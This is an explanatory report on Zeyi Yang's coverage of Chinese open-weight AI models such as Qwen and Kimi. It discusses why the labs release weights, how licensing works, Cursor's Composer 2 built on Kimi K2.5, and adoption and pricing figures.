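# Zeyi Yang's reporting on Chinese open-weight AI models such as Qwen and Kimi

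## Who Zeyi Yang is and what an open-weight model is

Zeyi Yang is a journalist who has covered Chinese technology, first for MIT Technology Review and now for WIRED. Since 2024, part of that work has been about Chinese AI companies that let anyone download their large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for free. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Many outsiders are puzzled that companies pay to train these models and then give them away. Two of the best-known Chinese model families are Qwen, from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, and Kimi, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI.

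Yang was the China and East Asia reporter at MIT Technology Review, covering semiconductors, electric cars, generative AI and social media, and writing a weekly newsletter, China Report. Yang was already explaining Chinese AI to foreigners by April 2023, when the hosts of NüVoices' podcast episode *What the West Gets Wrong about TikTok with Zeyi Yang* (2023) asked about China's first reactions to ChatGPT as well as about TikTok. According to the Shorty Awards, a social-media prize with Yang on its jury, Yang's earlier work appeared in Protocol, Rest of World, the South China Morning Post, Nikkei Asia and Columbia Journalism Review. Yang was still writing for MIT Technology Review in July 2024 but had moved to WIRED by January 2025. That month, the Chinese startup DeepSeek became world news, and Yang was the guest on KCRW's *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*, a public-radio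 segment about the company.

### What downloaded weights allow

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for applying them has a copy of the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the list of weights on its own or a partner's servers. Outsiders use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the list. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on the Chinese labs, defines open-weight models as those whose weights users may freely download, use and modify.

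Moonshot's latest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was closed for about two weeks before the company released its weights. It went on sale through Moonshot's apps and API on 23 October 2026, at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it was "not yet open weights", though Moonshot had promised them by 4 November. Until then, customers could only send the model questions and pay for the answers. Moonshot then posted the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, which meant the model could run on servers other than Moonshot's. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei announced software support for running it on Huawei's Ascend systems.

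Companies with confidential records often choose open-weight models mainly because they can run them on their own hardware. A hospital or bank can then process its text without sending it to someone else's machines, as it would have to with an API. Many Chinese public agencies have done the same. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 count of at least 72 local government bodies that had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

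Open weights also make access to a model less dependent on its developer. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Customers of a closed model have to wait when that happens. Once weights are public, other companies with spare machines can host the model and sell access to it, as far as the licence allows. The developer can also retire a model from its API or replace it with a new version overnight, but it can't remove or change a copy that a customer has downloaded.

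Open weights also make a model easier to modify. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use, and it costs far less than starting from nothing. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers can make only the kinds of changes on offer and never receive the altered model. With open weights, users can fine-tune the model themselves and keep the result. AI Singapore, a national research programme, used Qwen as the base of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for the languages of Southeast Asia. After building its large R1 model, DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. The resulting models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, imitated R1's step-by-step reasoning and cost much less to run.

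"Anyone may download it" is a statement about permission, though, and the largest models ask a lot of the person downloading. Kimi K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). A data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is a common size, and it would take twenty of them merely to hold the weights. (Spread over 2.8 trillion parameters, 1.56 terabytes works out at about four and a half bits per number, so Moonshot must already have published them in a compact, low-precision form.)

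Kimi K3 and most comparable Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which makes each answer cheaper to produce without shrinking the model's files. The network contains many specialised parts, and only a few of them work on any given token. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, under 4 percent. An operator therefore needs the computing power for a mid-sized model but enough memory for a giant one. In practice, mostly cloud companies and well-equipped firms run the biggest open-weight models themselves, and everyone else rents from them or picks a smaller model.

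### What stays hidden

Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get its training data. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that many people would reserve the term "open source" for models released with their data and training code, and few models meet that standard. The four Chinese model families in their comparison all came with weights, architecture and code, but the comparison does not list training data among the released materials.

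The gap matters because nobody can recover the training documents from the weights, apart from scraps of text that the model has memorised. An outsider with a complete copy of Kimi K2 can study it, change it and measure how well it writes software, but can't tell from the weights whether the test problems were in the training data. If they were, the score means much less. The weights also don't show which books and websites Moonshot used, what it filtered out, or how much of the material came from another company's model. Without the data, no one can repeat the training to check the developer's account of it.

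Technical reports fill some of this in. DeepSeek published one two days after R1 and later a peer-reviewed version with twelve pages on safety. Alibaba published its Qwen3 report two weeks after the model. These reports are strongest on methods and benchmark scores, though the scores are usually the developer's own. The public tends to learn only the quantity of training data. For example, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, puts the training text for Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 at 36 trillion tokens, a figure that doesn't show what the text contained.

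The same article concedes that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Journalists, including Yang, often use the looser term. For example, the headline of a July 2024 article by Yang has "open-source AI" where "open-weight" would be stricter.

Models that are free to download can still come with conditions. Alibaba's first open model, in 2023, was free for commercial use only to organisations with fewer than 100 million monthly users. Terms have generally loosened since then. By 2025 Alibaba was releasing Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek and Z.ai were using the MIT License. Both are standard software licences that permit nearly everything, including resale. Moonshot still requires a product that uses Kimi K2 to display the model's name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Some open-source advocates objected even to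 that requirement.

### The four labs

Alibaba Cloud, which makes Qwen, is the computing arm of a large publicly traded company and has substantial resources. It publishes models in many sizes. The Qwen3 series alone ranged from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion, and supported 119 languages.

DeepSeek is a private startup in Hangzhou founded by Liang Wenfeng. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funds it. It is known for mathematics, reasoning and doing a lot with limited computing power.

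Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, focuses on coding and on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Yang Zhilin founded and runs the company.

Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu AI, began at Tsinghua University, and its investors include state bodies. Its GLM models are general-purpose. By August 2026 the latest line was GLM-5.3, and Fortune (2026) reported that many people expected a larger version to rival the best American models at hacking.

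Although Alibaba competes with Moonshot and Z.ai, it has invested in both, as has the internet company Tencent. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. One is Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the country's loudest defenders of closed models until the company reversed course in June 2025.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

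- **August 2023, Qwen-7B.** Alibaba published a 7-billion-parameter model and a chat version of it, both cut-down relatives of the Tongyi Qianwen model it had introduced that April. TechNode called it the first of China's technology giants to take this step.
- **June 2024, Qwen2.** The second generation arrived on 7 June, with Qwen2.5 following in September.
- **January 2025, DeepSeek R1.** This was a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It had 671 billion parameters, came out on 20 January and set off the largest one-day loss of market value in US history, at the chipmaker Nvidia.
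- **July 2025, Kimi K2.** Moonshot released it on 11 July with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion work on each token.
- **July 2026, Kimi K3.** Moonshot announced the model on 16 July by American clocks, as SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) dates it, which was already the 17th in Beijing. The weights followed on 27 July, according to Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in about a million tokens of text at once. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency, cited a third place in the overall ranking of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.
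- **November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro.** This is K3 with a great deal of extra training on top, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, and it is the same size. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, three behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The headline models grew four-hundredfold in three years, from Qwen-7B to Kimi K3. A good home computer can run Qwen-7B but not Kimi K3. This growth is partly why "open" has come to mean something different in practice for the largest models, though the labs still publish small ones.

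Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models before DeepSeek's R1, which made the trend famous and is often credited with starting it. Alibaba had been giving away weights for seventeen months when R1 came out, and Yang had written about Chinese companies' bet on open models half a year before R1's release.

### Yang's articles on the subject

Four articles carry Yang's confirmed byline and bear on Chinese language models and their release abroad:

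- "How to access Chinese LLM chatbots across the world", MIT Technology Review, 23 July 2024
- "Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI", MIT Technology Review, 24 July 2024
- "How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI", WIRED, January 2025
- "China's Open AI Models Are Challenging Silicon Valley's Playbook", WIRED, July 2026

The Hoover Institution lists the first two articles in a news digest. The third appears in a University of Technology Sydney (UTS) notice dated 25 January 2025, which places it within days of R1's release. The fourth came out in the same month as Kimi K3.

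The evidence for what Yang argued is uneven. The research tools could not access WIRED's pages, so this report relies only on the titles, bylines and dates of his two articles there, plus what other outlets have reported about them. It also has only the title of the chatbot guide of 23 July 2024. "Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI" therefore provides most of the evidence, and the next section begins with its account of the labs' motives.

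MIT Technology Review kept covering Chinese open models after Yang left. Its 2026 articles on them are by Caiwei Chen but could easily be mistaken for Yang's. Hyunwoo Choo summarised one of them, from 21 April, for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, naming the magazine but no author.

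## Why Chinese labs give their models away

Yang's July 2024 article "Why Chinese companies are betting on open-source AI" gives three practical explanations. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, says free Qwen models bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. Yang writes that start-ups reach the market faster by adapting an established open model than by training their own. Eugene Cheah, an AI entrepreneur, says chip shortages push Chinese groups to try unusual, cheaper designs.

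Only Xu's point directly explains why a lab would publish its weights. The point about start-ups explains why a company would download a model, and Cheah's explains why Chinese models are designed the way they are. Evidence from the following two years supports all three to some degree. But the labs have also given their own reasons, and Moonshot has started asking the larger resellers of its free model to sign a contract.

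### Free models, paid servers

Xu's argument depends on Alibaba's business of renting out servers. Alibaba earns nothing when a developer downloads a Qwen model, but a developer who builds a product on the model eventually needs servers to run it, and Alibaba can collect rent on those for years.

Alibaba gave a loftier reason for opening its first models in 2023. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, said the aim was to "enable more developers to reap the benefits of generative AI", according to TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023). The terms fit Xu's account better, because they capped free commercial use and so excluded the companies with the most to spend on computing.

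*Kimi's Tightrope*, published in Interconnected, describes how Alibaba has since tried selling the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. One would expect this if the free models were meant to attract customers. The article isn't independent support, because Interconnected is Xu's newsletter, and it doesn't show how much cloud business the free models bring in.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have no general cloud business for their open models to support. They sell API access to their own models, in competition with any outside host that downloads the same weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained to investors how his company deals with this competition, in a closed meeting whose transcript leaked in July 2026. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, date the meeting to May and report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the text. 刘 (2026),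 in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, reports that DeepSeek did not respond when asked about it. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, call the comments only "widely attributed" to Liang, but also report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round within days of the leak.

In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new servers pay for themselves in about ten months. He equates this with a sixfold return, which would fit servers that last five years, since sixty months of income is six times the purchase price. He says an outside host can't make money at DeepSeek's prices because it can't run the model as cheaply. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold return, a host could charge twenty times cost and still undercut it. Open weights therefore limit what DeepSeek can charge, but it can still earn money from the model as long as it runs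 it more cheaply than anyone else.

An earlier figure from DeepSeek is close to this. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites the company's February 2025 analysis, which put R1's average daily API income at $562,027 and profit at 545 percent of cost. Income would then be about six and a half times cost. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, though, and neither measures what an outside host pays to run the same model.

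Liang presents the low price as restraint. He says DeepSeek could double it and customers would use about as many tokens as before. But competition would also hold the price down, since doubling it would let other hosts enter the market. It isn't clear from the transcript how much of the restraint is voluntary.

### Building on someone else's model

Yang's point about start-ups was easy to confirm at the time. That same month, a sister publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr published an interview with Liang, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. The interviewer remarked that most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and went straight to applications. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted to release a product quickly, but said DeepSeek had to study new architectures because it was pursuing artificial general intelligence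 (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can.

In 2024, Liang described the benefit to DeepSeek as a division of labour in which it would do the research and other companies would build business and consumer products on top. He still hoped for this in 2026, when he told investors he would like to see thousands or tens of thousands of companies built on DeepSeek's models.

Licences have made such borrowing easier. After R1, Apache 2.0 became close to the default for Chinese open models, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, and companies could put a model into a product without studying unfamiliar terms. Permissive licences also mean that a start-up running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines owes DeepSeek nothing. ChinaTalk infers that the business customers who make up DeepSeek's largest source of revenue must be paying for API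 tokens. So wide adoption brings in revenue only if some adopters find paying for the API less trouble than running the model themselves. Many probably do. Liang told investors that lowering the costs takes a lot of engineering, which few companies are willing or able to organise.

### Chip shortages and cheaper designs

DeepSeek had provided a good example of Cheah's argument before Yang's article appeared. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of each earlier token to refer back to, and in a long conversation these records take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek V2, released in May 2024, compresses them using a method called multi-head latent attention. According to the 36Kr article, this method uses 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual one. The compression and a mixture-of-experts design together cut the cost of running the model to 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth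 of the cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A price war among Chinese developers followed.

Liang connected this work to scarce computing power. He estimated that China's best labs needed twice the computing power of the world's leaders because of weaker architectures and training methods, and had to double it again because their models learned less from the same data, so they needed four times as much for the same result. American export controls kept them from buying enough advanced chips to make up the difference. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. In elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of his remarks whose wording is approximate, he added that a lab with limited chips can train a larger model if each calculation takes fewer resources, while big companies can simply add resources.

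Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said much the same. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Zhang told the World Economic Forum the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. K3 has its own form of attention, which NVIDIA lists as Kimi Delta Attention. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that the new architecture gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of computing. "Intelligence" has no standard unit, so that number depends on the benchmarks Moonshot chose.

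KCRW also mentioned efficiency when it introduced DeepSeek to listeners in January 2025, with Yang as its guest. The station's page has no transcript of what Yang said.

Still, scarcity explains only part of these designs. The idea for latent attention came from a young DeepSeek researcher who had been looking at how attention methods had evolved, and a team then spent months making it work. Curiosity and free time seem to have mattered at least as much as the shortage. The size of the shortage is also uncertain. ChinaTalk cites a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, though DeepSeek acknowledged only 10,000 of the older A100s. Scarcity can also prevent experiments. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had set aside many technical approaches for lack of resources, which is the opposite of the effect Cheah described.

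A lab could keep an efficient design secret. Chip limits give a lab a reason to publish weights only when it can't serve all its customers, as happened to Moonshot in 2026.

### Respect, recruits and rivals

Liang gave mostly non-commercial reasons in the 2024 interview. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it gave its innovations away. Liang replied that secrecy protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI's closed approach hadn't stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and researchers feel accomplished when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned the company respect.

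This makes more sense alongside what he told investors two years later. He said keeping the team stable was the one interest DeepSeek could not compromise on. If so, openness is a fairly cheap way to keep researchers who could earn more elsewhere. In AI Proem's *The reasons to open source*, Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, describes how Qwen, Kimi, GLM and others use openness to win attention and hire talent.

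"Cost nothing" was too strong. In remarks collected elsewhere, Liang describes open source as giving up some profit in exchange for staff cohesion and public goodwill. His promises have also softened a little. In 2024 he said flatly that DeepSeek would not go closed, but in 2026, by 刘's account, he told investors that its strongest models would "probably" stay open. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* also relays this account. Between the two statements, DeepSeek went from having no short-term plans to raise money to taking about 51 billion yuan in its first outside round. Liang put in about 20 billion of that himself, so he is still in a good position to resist investors who would prefer a closed model.

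Liang told the investors that openness at Zhipu, now Z.ai, felt somewhat forced, whereas for DeepSeek it was "our original intention". That is a rival's opinion, but pressure from competitors is a plausible reason to release open models. The Wire China reports that many more Chinese companies released them after DeepSeek's success. By June 2025 the labs were competing more fiercely with each other than with American companies, according to Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. When several good models are free, a company with a closed one has to persuade customers that it is worth the extra money and the loss of control.

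### Moonshot's change of course

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected, it got so little traction that the company decided to open later generations. The timing suggests that DeepSeek's example helped. Its R1 model made the small Chinese lab world-famous in January 2025, and Kimi K2 came out that July. Xu has come to put more weight on this kind of motive. In the podcast episode *Why it sucks to work in AI in China*, he and his host discuss openness as one of the few real ways for Chinese AI companies to win users abroad.

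Customers kept paying Moonshot after it began giving models away, which rules out the simplest objection, that nobody pays for what they can download. *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that the company passed that mark in early March 2026, about a month after it released the open-weight K2.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the figure above $200 million by May. But K2.5 was better than its predecessors, so a closed version might have sold well too.

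Moonshot was short of computing capacity by then. Some business customers had offered spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars for priority on its servers, CnTechPost reports, and in July demand for K3 forced it to stop taking subscriptions. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Chan thinks chip restrictions make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese labs but don't fully explain why they do it.

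Outside hosts began offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, offered the model from seven providers that day (Willison, 2026). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the extra capacity did not immediately start a price war.

### Who has to pay for Kimi K3

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but Moonshot wants some control over who resells the model. Its licence restricts "Model as a Service", which means selling access to the model in a way that gives customers meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company that does this needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

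A hosting company with no affiliates and $5 million in revenue over its best 12 months can download K3, sell access and keep all the income, as long as it includes the copyright notice and obeys the law. A host with $30 million in revenue has to reach an agreement with Moonshot first, even if only $1 million of that comes from K3, because the clause counts all revenue. The smaller host would also need an agreement if it belonged to a group with $30 million in revenue.

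A company with $30 million in annual revenue that isn't in the hosting business has much more freedom. It can use K3 internally without an agreement, or build it into a feature of its own app. The app wouldn't have to display the name "Kimi K3". That requirement, which Moonshot carried over from K2, starts at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and the company's revenue is only $2.5 million a month.

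Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, which cites Reuters. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* adds that Moonshot has made similar offers to other major customers. It reports that the talks were at an early stage, with the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token counts unresolved. If the $30 million host earned $10 million of its revenue from K3 and accepted 30 percent, it would owe Moonshot $3 million, while the $5 million host would owe nothing.

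DeepSeek responds to this problem by trying to price outside hosts out of the market, while Moonshot needs their servers and asks for a share of their income. K3 is still an open-weight model, but its licence is much more restrictive than those that had become normal in China after R1. Willison points out that Moonshot's own materials avoid calling K3 open source.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials have been less careful with the term "open source". Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch. Scientific American reports that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that month. Free models let China present itself as the country that shares the technology.

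This political support doesn't show that the state told the labs to publish. Alibaba had released its first open model three years before Xi's speech. In his 2024 interview, Liang expressed a patriotic wish for China to contribute to technology instead of freeriding, but he didn't mention any government instruction. The state's financial stake in DeepSeek is also small. 刘 cites earlier reports that the national AI investment fund put about 980 million yuan into the 2026 round, less than 2 percent of the total.

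Xi put equal stress on security, and the two aims can conflict. To control a dangerous capability, a government can order a company to shut down an API, but it can't recall downloaded weights. Observers disagree about whether Beijing will restrict releases as the models get stronger. Beijing did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights in July. A restriction would probably hurt Alibaba the least, since it can already sell its best model through its own cloud. Moonshot would lose the outside servers it needs to meet demand.

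## How Western developers took up the models

Yang's July 2024 article gave an early example of an American company building on a Chinese model. Abacus AI had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen and released the result as "Liberated Qwen". In the same article, Kevin Xu said that ideas were now flowing from China to the United States as well as the other way. One fine-tuned model was weak evidence for his claim, at a time when most Chinese start-ups were still copying the architecture of Meta's Llama.

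WIRED had better evidence eighteen months later. On 22 January 2026, it published an analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen was part of more than 60 from US authors. The Deep View credits WIRED without naming a reporter, so there is no basis for crediting Yang. Borrowing went both ways, though both numbers are small next to 5,000. Using Qwen in a paper also doesn't necessarily mean taking an idea from Alibaba, since researchers often just need a decent free model to try a method on.

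### From a download to a product

A company building a product on a Chinese model first chooses one, ideally by trying several on its own tasks. It may then fine-tune the model on its own data. To run the model, it can use its own servers or rent them from an American host. By late 2025, KrASIA reported, Together AI was hosting a Qwen coding model and the chipmaker Cerebras was about to promote Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Finally, the company puts the model inside its product and sells the product under its own brand. Customers may not know that a Chinese lab was involved, as happened with the coding tool Cursor.

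### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, the American company that makes Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. In its announcement, the company promised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and didn't mention Moonshot. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer who posts as Fynn discovered within hours that it was built on a Kimi model. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server to read its outgoing requests, one of which contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn's post, which included the line "At least rename the model ID," got 2.6 million views.

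Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. VentureBeat still raised the possibility that Cursor had not met the licence's attribution terms at launch.

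Some users had suspected months before that Cursor was using a Chinese model. In late 2025, developers noticed Chinese text in code from its first Composer model, according to KrASIA. That was weaker evidence than a model name, since any model trained on multilingual text can switch to Chinese. Around the same time, Cursor's rival Windsurf confirmed that its new model came from Z.ai.

Cursor was much more open after Fynn's discovery. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains the choice. It lists three candidates, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi scored highest on only one of the team's three tests, coding knowledge, with 83.2 percent against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was better at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting the text of Cursor's private code. The team picked Kimi because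 its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored scores on complete coding tasks because its own training would change them so much.

Outsiders have suggested reasons Cursor didn't choose an American model. VentureBeat points out that Meta had indefinitely delayed its largest Llama 4 model and that Google's Gemma 3 had at most 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, stresses that gpt-oss was eight months old, while Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old. These are guesses about Cursor's reasoning, but large, recent American open-weight models were in fact scarce that spring.

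Cursor then trained the model in two stages. It first continued Kimi's original training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding jobs in simulated Cursor sessions and training strengthened whatever had earned a good score. The method is a variant of GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO makes several attempts at the same problem and compares each one's score with the group's average. The original version also divides by the spread of scores within the group. Cursor dropped that step because the spread is tiny when all the attempts are equally correct, and dividing by it exaggerates trivial differences. Xu's point about ideas applies here, since an American company was improving one Chinese lab's model with a method adapted from another.

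The training helped most on Cursor's own kind of work. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real sessions, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.6 got 58.2 and GPT-5.4 got 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for K2.5. (In Cursor's setup K2.5 managed only 65.1, so part of any such comparison depends on who runs the test.)

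Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, starting from scratch would have taken about a third more computing than Cursor used. The base probably saved Cursor more in time and expertise than in computing.

Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but it was already planning to stop using Kimi. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that in June Cursor announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, which it was training from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit on over 100,000 chips. Kimi had let Cursor compete before it had the chips to train its own base model. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August. Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned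 Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November Anysphere, Cursor's developer, told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

### Airbnb, DoorDash and others

Many adopters modify the model much less. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) gives several examples. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, says the company delegates "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi and gets better quality for less money. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June 2026 that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM.

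These accounts come from the executives themselves and don't show how much each company relies on Chinese models for its AI work. Airbnb has since said it uses only "a limited number" of them, all open and run through approved American providers. It said this while Congress was asking questions, so it had a reason to make the number sound small.

Two suppliers of legal software have gone further. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Thomson Reuters had adapted Qwen for document-review tasks it had previously run on Claude. Harvey, which had built its product on closed American models, trained its new Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Harvey reported that Tenet beat K3 and the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, though, like Cursor, it was comparing a specialized model with general-purpose ones in the specialized model's own field.

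### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Anecdotes can't show how common any of this is, and the available statistics each measure something different. Hugging Face counts downloads of a model's files. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The Deep View reports that Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded model family in September 2025 and had more than 700 million downloads by January 2026. But download counts don't show how many people use a model, because a test system that fetches a small Qwen model every night adds 365 downloads a year and a bank that downloads it once for ten thousand employees adds one.

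Hugging Face also shows which models people have modified and uploaded again, as Abacus AI did with Qwen. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivative models had a Chinese base. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that derivatives of Alibaba's models outnumbered those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. An upload at least shows that someone worked on a model, though it may be only a hobby project. The count also leaves out models that weren't uploaded, such as Composer 2, which Cursor offers only through its own product.

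OpenRouter measures actual use in tokens, but only within its own marketplace. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an OpenRouter study of 100 trillion tokens in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in late 2025. By mid-July 2026, they held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Gordon reports that they accounted for 57 percent of the tokens US firms used on OpenRouter in one week that month.

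The shift looks smaller in spending data than that figure suggests. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' expenses, found that 6.1 percent of those buying AI in July 2026 paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Fortune reports that Anthropic's share was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's 39.7 percent, and that Ramp's economist had not yet seen open models reduce spending on either. Some of the payments to open-model platforms must also have been for American models.

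Both sets of numbers can be right. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while a large firm with an Anthropic contract has little reason to use it. Token counts also favour cheaper models. In July, $50 bought a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5 or about 57 million from DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a firm that spent $50 on each would have got 98 percent of its tokens from DeepSeek. Most likely, Chinese models were doing cheap, high-volume work for a minority of American businesses.

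None of these measures covers all business use, because a company can run a model on its own servers without reporting it. According to Tunguz, Cursor had more than a million daily users when Composer 2 came out. All their use of Composer 2, which is based on Kimi, could have appeared in the Hugging Face and OpenRouter numbers as a single download.

### Price against performance

The Chinese models' price advantage depends heavily on which ones a buyer compares. These are list prices for a million tokens of output in the second half of 2026, from Gordon, Fortune and Willison:

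| Model | Developer | Price | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50.00 | July |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15.00 | July |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 | July |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | July |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | $0.50 | August |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $20.00 | October |
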